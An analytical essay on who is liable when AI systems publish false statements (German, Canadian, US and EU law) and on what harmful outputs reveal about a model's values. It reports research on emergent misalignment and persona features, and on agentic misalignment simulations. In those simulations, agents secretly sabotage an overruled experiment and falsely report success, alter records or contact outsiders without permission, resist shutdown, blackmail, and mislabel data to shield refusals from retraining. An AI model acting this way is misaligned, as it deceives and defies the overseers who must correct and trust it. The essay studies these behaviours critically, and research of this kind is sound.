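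A case in Aachen shows that a false statement can come from accurate pages. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. The doctor reported the mistake to Google twice, and Google declined to act. On September 24, 2026, the regional court issued an interim order against Google, following the Munich court's reasoning and adding that Google knew about the error. If the pages about the other professor were accurate, their authors did nothing wrong.

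The Aachen court also reasoned that Google's AI would have recognised the error if Google had shown it the doctor's objections. That is weak evidence, since a model may agree with anyone who challenges it. Comparing the answer with the source pages would have been a better check.

### Rulings that did not ask where the statement came from

In September 2025, a regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop repeating Grok's false claim that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the German government (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account. The court didn't examine whether Grok had found the claim in a post, inferred it or learned it in training. According to the published text, it is unknown whether the order is final.

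A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but another page on its website stated the opposite. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misinformed Moffatt, and awarded him about C$812 including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

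Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal could still decide the case because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part was less accurate than another. The Munich court likewise rejected Google's argument that users could check the links.

### Defamation cases in the United States

The German rulings were orders to stop making a statement, and the rule used in Aachen doesn't require fault, as Pfitzer explains. Defamation claims in the United States usually require it, which makes them harder to win even when an AI has clearly invented something.

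In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint. ChatGPT correctly summarised passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it only a web link, it first replied that it couldn't open links, and later invented a summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. ChatGPT therefore made the accusation without the real document in its context, and the false content came from the model.

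A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court found a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that OpenAI had warned users about errors and that Riehl admitted he didn't believe the claim. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn also argued that, given its warnings and its work to reduce such errors, the company was not even negligent. They report that the judge adopted all their arguments.

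That reasoning may not help Google against Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after Google searches returned a statement that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. No such lawsuit existed, and according to the complaint, none of the sources Google cited mentioned one. If so, these customers, unlike Riehl, believed the statement and acted on it. Wolf River sued in March 2025, and no court appears to have ruled on Google's liability by early December 2026.

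In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a suit over false accusations by Google's earlier chatbot, Bard. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck accuses Google of deliberately training its AI to be biased against him, partly because the chatbot told him so. The judge would not rule out, before the parties had exchanged evidence, that an AI could examine its own programming. But a chatbot that invents accusations can also invent an account of its training. Google's training records would be much better evidence. (Starbuck had also sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim, but dropped that case.)

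### Who provided the information?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, US courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". This protects a website from most claims over its users' posts. It is less clear how the rule applies when a model retrieves a post and rewrites it.

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues for protecting generative AI, comparing it with neutral systems that only deliver other people's information. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the Supreme Court found that Twitter was not liable for recommending terrorist content. But that case concerned aiding terrorism, not Section 230, and Twitter had not written the posts. Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not protect chatbots. Daily Journal's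 *Defamation by chatbot* agrees, and notes that when it was written, no court had explicitly extended the protection to AI-generated text.

Two rulings on Facebook from March 2026 suggest that courts may treat AI that helps write content differently from algorithms that promote it. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, a court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in *Bouck* because the company's AI had allegedly helped to write the advertisements. In *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs complained about how Facebook's algorithms had promoted content, the court accepted the defence. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost later, because federal securities law overrode their claims.

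Both sides of this distinction could apply to the builder's case. The forum post's author made the accusation of fraud, but the assistant reported it as a conviction. A court might protect an exact quotation from the post and still hold the company responsible for the invented conviction.

A claim about the model's design might avoid the question. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, notes that courts have sometimes allowed claims about a system's design or safety features even when other people's content contributed to the harm. The builder could argue that the developer released a model that too readily reports accusations as convictions. That claim would be about a disposition in the weights, so tests with many different pages would be better evidence for it than one bad answer.

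### What the new European rules change

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries must adopt it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Manufacturers must pay for certain harms caused by a defect even if they weren't negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account how people can be expected to use it. For an assistant that searches the web, expected use includes retrieving misleading pages.

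The builder probably could not use the directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not damage to reputation alone. It fits the earlier example of dangerous medical advice better, although that case would also be uncertain. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes mere information, so a manufacturer might argue that the advice was information and the software worked properly. The injured person could reply that an AI system that generates dangerous advice is itself unsafe software.

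The rules on evidence could matter as much as the definition of a defect. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the injured person shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. People without access to the weights or logs would therefore not always have to separate the model's contribution from the document's.

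A manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the injured person just because a third party, such as the author of a bad page, also contributed to the damage. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. A warning is also not enough to make a defective product safe, whereas OpenAI's warnings helped the company in *Walters*.

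The AI Act, in contrast, mainly gives companies duties to regulators and to each other. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and explain their capabilities and limits to companies that build on them. A company that sells an AI system under its own name is normally a "provider" with its own duties, while a "deployer" uses a system in its work. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight, keep logs, and make sure any input data they control is suitable. Most of the high-risk duties did not yet apply in early December 2026, and they would not usually cover an ordinary search assistant.

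These duties could help a court decide what a careful company would have done, but breaking them doesn't automatically entitle a victim to compensation. The Munich court found that the Act allowed the publisher to complain to a regulator, not to sue Google.

### Strict liability or liability that follows control

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm caused by its model even if it had taken reasonable care. One argument for this is that developers have the weights, the training records and the ability to run tests, while victims may have only a screenshot. If victims had to prove which part of training was careless, developers would often win because nobody else could investigate. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to fix problems that no regulator had thought to prohibit.

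The main objection is that developers don't control every context. An operator could choose bad sources and leave the developer responsible for the results. A developer who has published a model's weights can't add a filter to other people's copies. Developers might also respond by training models to refuse useful requests or to ignore accurate documents.

Assigning liability according to what each party controls would avoid some of these problems. The operator would be liable for the system prompt and the choice of sources, the developer for weaknesses that ordinary use could be expected to expose, and an attacker for deliberately planted text. Each would have an incentive to make the repairs that only they can make, or can make most cheaply. But when an output needs several causes, each party can truthfully say that it also depended on another party. The builder might have to sue an anonymous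 forum user, an operator and a developer, and lose to all three because she couldn't prove what each had contributed.

The better approach is to decide separately who compensates the victim and who finally bears the cost. The accused builder should be able to claim first from the company that presented the accusation as an answer, without proving whether it came from the weights or the context. That company could then recover some of the money from the developer by showing that the model repeated unverified accusations from many kinds of sources and that comparable models did so much less often. If most models made the same accusation when given the operator's line about controversies, the operator should bear more of the cost.

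## What does a harmful output show about a model's values?

One harmful output is often weak evidence that a model has bad values, because a model with good values might have produced the same output in the same context. People usually use "values" to mean a model's broad disposition to favour some outcomes over others across many contexts. Courts can decide who pays for a harmful output without knowing the model's values, but a developer choosing whether to release, retrain or withdraw the model needs to know them, because a model with bad values may cause harm in contexts that nobody has tested.

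### How much one output can show

Suppose that 10% of the models in a group have bad values and the rest have good values. Under high pressure, such as an impossible deadline combined with a threat of replacement, a model with bad values does harm in 60% of runs and one with good values does harm in 30%. In a neutral context, the rates are 5% and 0.05%. An investigator who sees one output from one of these models can apply Bayes's rule by multiplying the prior odds that the model has bad values by the likelihood ratio.

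The prior odds are 1/9. A harmful output under pressure multiplies them by 60/30, or 2, giving odds of 2/9, or a probability of 18%. A harmful output in the neutral context multiplies them by 5/0.05, or 100, giving odds of 100/9, or a probability of 92%.

| Context | Probability of bad values after a harmful output | After a harmless output |
|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 18% | 6% |
| Neutral | 92% | 9.6% |

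A badly disposed model does harm twelve times as often under pressure as in the neutral context, but harm under pressure is much weaker evidence of bad values because good models often do it too. A harmless output is mildly reassuring under pressure but is almost no evidence of good values in the neutral context, where both kinds of model nearly always behave well (last column).

Rerunning the model helps only if the investigator knows how often well-disposed models do harm in the same situation. Suppose the model does harm in 58 of 100 high-pressure runs. If models with bad values do harm in 60% of such runs and well-disposed models in 30%, this result multiplies the odds that the model has bad values by about 18 million. If the rate for well-disposed models is actually 55%, it multiplies them by only 1.1. The runs measure this model's own rate fairly well, but nobody has a set of models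 known to have good values from which to measure the well-disposed rate. Investigators usually compare the model with other companies' models instead.

### Kelley's three questions

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people explain an act by looking at what it varies with. His three kinds of evidence correspond to experiments that investigators can run on models:

| Kelley's term | Question | Experiment | Result that points to the weights |
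|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Do other models do it here? | Same context, different models | Few others do it |
| Distinctiveness | Does this model do it elsewhere? | Same model, different contexts | It does it in many contexts |
| Consistency | Does it do it again? | Same model and context, many runs | It does it in most runs |

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which each of twelve models worked as a research agent at an AI company. The agent had objected to an experiment that would weaken a model's ability to report on itself, and its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it replaced a file needed for training with zeros, so that the experiment had no effect, and then reported success. In eight other runs, it interfered but told the team.

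All eleven other models also interfered in some runs, but they did so openly except in one run, where Kimi K2.6 hid what it had done. By Kelley's test, much of the interference is due to the scenario and much of the concealment to Gemini's weights. Gemini also acted secretly in a simulated cybersecurity job and in a scenario where its operator wanted to shut it down. These examples are individual transcripts that the researchers selected, so they are weaker evidence of how widely the tendency extends. The researchers developed the sabotage scenario largely by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A scenario developed by testing a different model might have made that model look unusual instead.

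Another of their simulations shows why consistency matters. A company founder asked an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs. In some runs it refused to help, and in others it contacted the founder's lawyer or warned the investors without permission. Someone who read only one transcript could conclude that GPT-5.5 generally helps with deception, refuses to help, or intervenes without permission.

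Kelley's test can also miss a fault that many models share. If most models behave badly in some context, the high consensus counts as evidence that the context caused the behavior, even though similar training may have given all of them the same weakness. The simulated attacks by Claude Mythos 5 and other developers' models could be an example.

### The dispute over human character

People tend to skip these comparisons. In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross named the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character and underestimate the effect of their situation. In an earlier experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and tended to think the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side. A model whose system prompt assigns it a ruthless character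 is in much the same position as those writers.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further, arguing in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. Another philosopher, John Doris, argued in *Lack of Character* (2002) that people rarely have broad traits such as honesty, though they may have narrow ones tied to particular situations. Both drew on experiments such as John Darley and Daniel Batson's study of theology students who came across a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry.

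Critics replied that a good character doesn't require acting the same way in every situation. Rachana Kamtekar pointed out that character involves weighing reasons, and the hurried students also had a reason to keep their appointment. The psychologist Seymour Epstein found that people's behaviour was much more stable when he averaged it over many days than when he compared single occasions.

An investigator can easily apply Epstein's remedy to a model by averaging over thousands of runs. But averages from one kind of situation may not apply to another. Kimi K3, for example, never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in most of its coding tasks. Doris's narrow traits describe that result better than "honest" or "dishonest" does.

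### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

The best evidence for broad traits in models comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48 questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model had apparently learned from the implied intent as well as from the code.

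Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned versions of it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They then compared the models before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into a large number of separate features:

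1. Measure how active each of 2.1 million features is on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Add each one to the original model's hidden states and measure how misaligned its answers become.
4. Check that subtracting the feature makes the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

Of the ten features that stood out, the one with the strongest effect seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Training on just 200 examples of good behaviour was also enough to remove the measured misalignment from a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

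Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found evidence that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same responses through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in the model's hidden states. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the derived directions to the model before fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes that behaviour spread.

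A single bad character doesn't explain all the results. For the EMERGE benchmark, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Their score for each behaviour is:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 50% to 70% gives 0.4, because it covers 40% of the possible increase. Each of the 104 fine-tuned models was also given the usual eight-question test. Among pairs of models with identical results on that test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the usual test but showed an increase of 0.18 in discrimination.

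The models also differed greatly in how easily training changed them. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest, but this doesn't prove that newer models have firmer values, because the fine-tuning method left parts of Qwen3.8-27B unchanged and Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 on deception.

Fine-tuned models also differ in how they describe themselves. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, 2026) asked six fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B whether they were more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Those trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave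 many harmful answers. If fine-tuning had simply given the models a misaligned persona, all six should have chosen the misaligned description.

Some of the misbehaviour may not involve bad intent. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. After this training, about 6% of its coherent answers to other questions were misaligned. They recommend using results like this as a baseline before attributing the remaining misalignment to a persona.

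### Broad misbehaviour from the context alone

*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) reports that bad examples from a narrow domain, placed in the context, can also produce broadly misaligned answers without any training. Unlike the effect of fine-tuning, this change ends when the examples are no longer in the context.

It isn't clear whether both routes work in the same way inside the model. Nadaf's results suggest that they overlap, because he found his directions by changing a system prompt and then used them to block the effect of fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the routes are fundamentally different. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models after either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. A language model scored the harmfulness of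 each answer from 0 to 100:

| Method | Average harmfulness | Correlation with distance from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 28 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | 50 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples | 17 | +0.43 |

After fine-tuning, the model's answers were less harmful the further a question's internal representation was from the training data. The other two methods did not show this pattern. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't make a model equally harmful on every question, but weak evidence that the methods work through different mechanisms. Distance seems to have been measured from the insecure code in every case, even though the prompted models had never seen that code. A fairer comparison would measure distance from the eight examples. Those examples were also openly evil, whereas Afonin and colleagues used narrow ones.

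A useful definition of a model's "underlying values" would cover how the model behaves by default across ordinary contexts, and how much it takes to change that behaviour. Both depend on the weights, and researchers can measure both. If either the weights or the context can produce broad misbehaviour, "underlying values" can't mean whatever a model is capable of doing, because a model would then have both good and bad values. The term also can't mean how a model behaves without any outside influence, because a model always needs a context.

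*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives an example of a default that persists when the context changes. A small Qwen model accepted no harmful requests at first and all of them after fine-tuning. A system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse lowered its acceptance rate to 26.2%, but the original model with the same prompt accepted none. The prompt therefore hid most of the change in the weights without removing it.

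Further training can also hide a bad tendency. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common repairs, including mixing good examples into the training data and training on good examples afterwards. After these repairs, models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave broadly when a certain trigger appeared in the context. Wang and colleagues' 200 good examples may therefore have changed the model's usual behaviour more than its range of possible behaviour.

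### Stable values, selected characters or a map of behaviour

Some researchers interpret this evidence as showing that models have stable values, which different contexts reveal. Lynch and colleagues lean towards this view when explaining a labelling experiment. They showed models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an operator's instruction, and asked them to label whether Claude had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". They also told the models that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models.

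Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that "compliant" labels would discourage the behaviour, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcript and the correct answer stayed the same, so the drop is strong evidence that the models were acting on the consequences of the label.

A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, usually because it refused to choose. The model still seems to have objected, though it mostly stopped acting on that objection dishonestly. A value can therefore be stable while the harmful act it leads to depends on the wording of a prompt. The researchers chose subjects that Claude models often care about, so the much lower error rates of other companies' models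 don't show that those models lack comparable values.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. A person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable, and the malice then appears on other subjects. Writing insecure code when the user asks for it shows only obedience, which explains why GPT-4o did not become malicious on other subjects when the training prompts requested insecure code.

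The "toxic persona" feature fits this account because it is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports another result that fits. Training on human-written documents linked to such features did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. This may be because only the answers provide evidence about the Assistant itself.

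Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute values to the Assistant, as readers do to a character in a novel, but are more wary of attributing them to the model that simulates it. They are unsure whether the Assistant explains everything the model does. At one extreme, the model would have goals of its own and only play the Assistant. At the other, it would have no goals and would run the character as an operating system runs a program.

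One of their experiments complicates the distinction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message describing a coin toss that would decide whether Claude received a task it liked or a harmful one. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It assigned 88% probability to the result that led to the task it liked and 1% to the other. The pretrained version usually assigned both about the same probability. Claude's preferences had affected text it was writing in the user's voice rather than the Assistant's.

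A third view is that once we know what a model does in each context, talking about its values adds nothing. Few researchers defend this outright. Li and colleagues come close, explaining emergent misalignment by distance from the training data instead of an evil persona. They also found that adding a few random tokens to a question could change a fine-tuned model's answers from fairly harmless to very harmful, which is hard to explain by character. Gupta and colleagues are more moderate, accepting words such as "deception" if researchers define them, but asking for experiments on causes before anyone makes claims about intent.

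Describing a model's values is useful if it predicts behaviour that nobody has observed yet. In the labelling experiment, describing the model as wanting to protect refusals predicted what would happen when the consequences changed. Such descriptions worked less well for Weckauff and colleagues' models, half of which behaved badly while describing themselves as good. The persona selection model best explains why a narrow lesson or a few examples can affect so many subjects, but it doesn't predict how consistent the resulting character will be. For now, claims about particular preferences, tested in several contexts, have better support than claims that a model is good or evil.

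### Do contrived tests show anything?

Much of this evidence comes from invented situations. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies took harmful actions in simulations involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Critics object that researchers can make almost any model misbehave if they adjust a scenario for long enough.

If a well-disposed model has a 2% chance of misbehaving in each of 100 different scenarios, it has an 87% chance of misbehaving at least once. A researcher who publishes only the transcript of that misbehavior has shown very little about the model's values. Kroiz and Singh found that current models usually misbehave consistently only in somewhat contrived scenarios. They also describe a test by Palisade Research in which models resisted being shut down. The models stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority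 over the task, even when the models were told that their developers would erase them.

Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they searched deliberately for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so they warn against using their failure rates to rank models. They ran each of the main scenarios 20 times per model, which is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rule out one that didn't appear.

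The objection is weaker against experiments that change one thing within a scenario. The labelling scenario was artificial in both versions, so its artificiality alone can't explain why reversing the consequences changed the answers. Good behaviour in a contrived test can also be informative, as the invented example showed, but only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%, so at least some of its good behaviour had depended on those representations.

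The amount of evidence needed also depends on the decision. Gupta and colleagues accept that a demonstration of harmful behaviour can justify monitoring or further investigation even if nobody knows why the behaviour happened. A developer can therefore restrict an agent that sabotages simulated experiments without first establishing that it has bad values.
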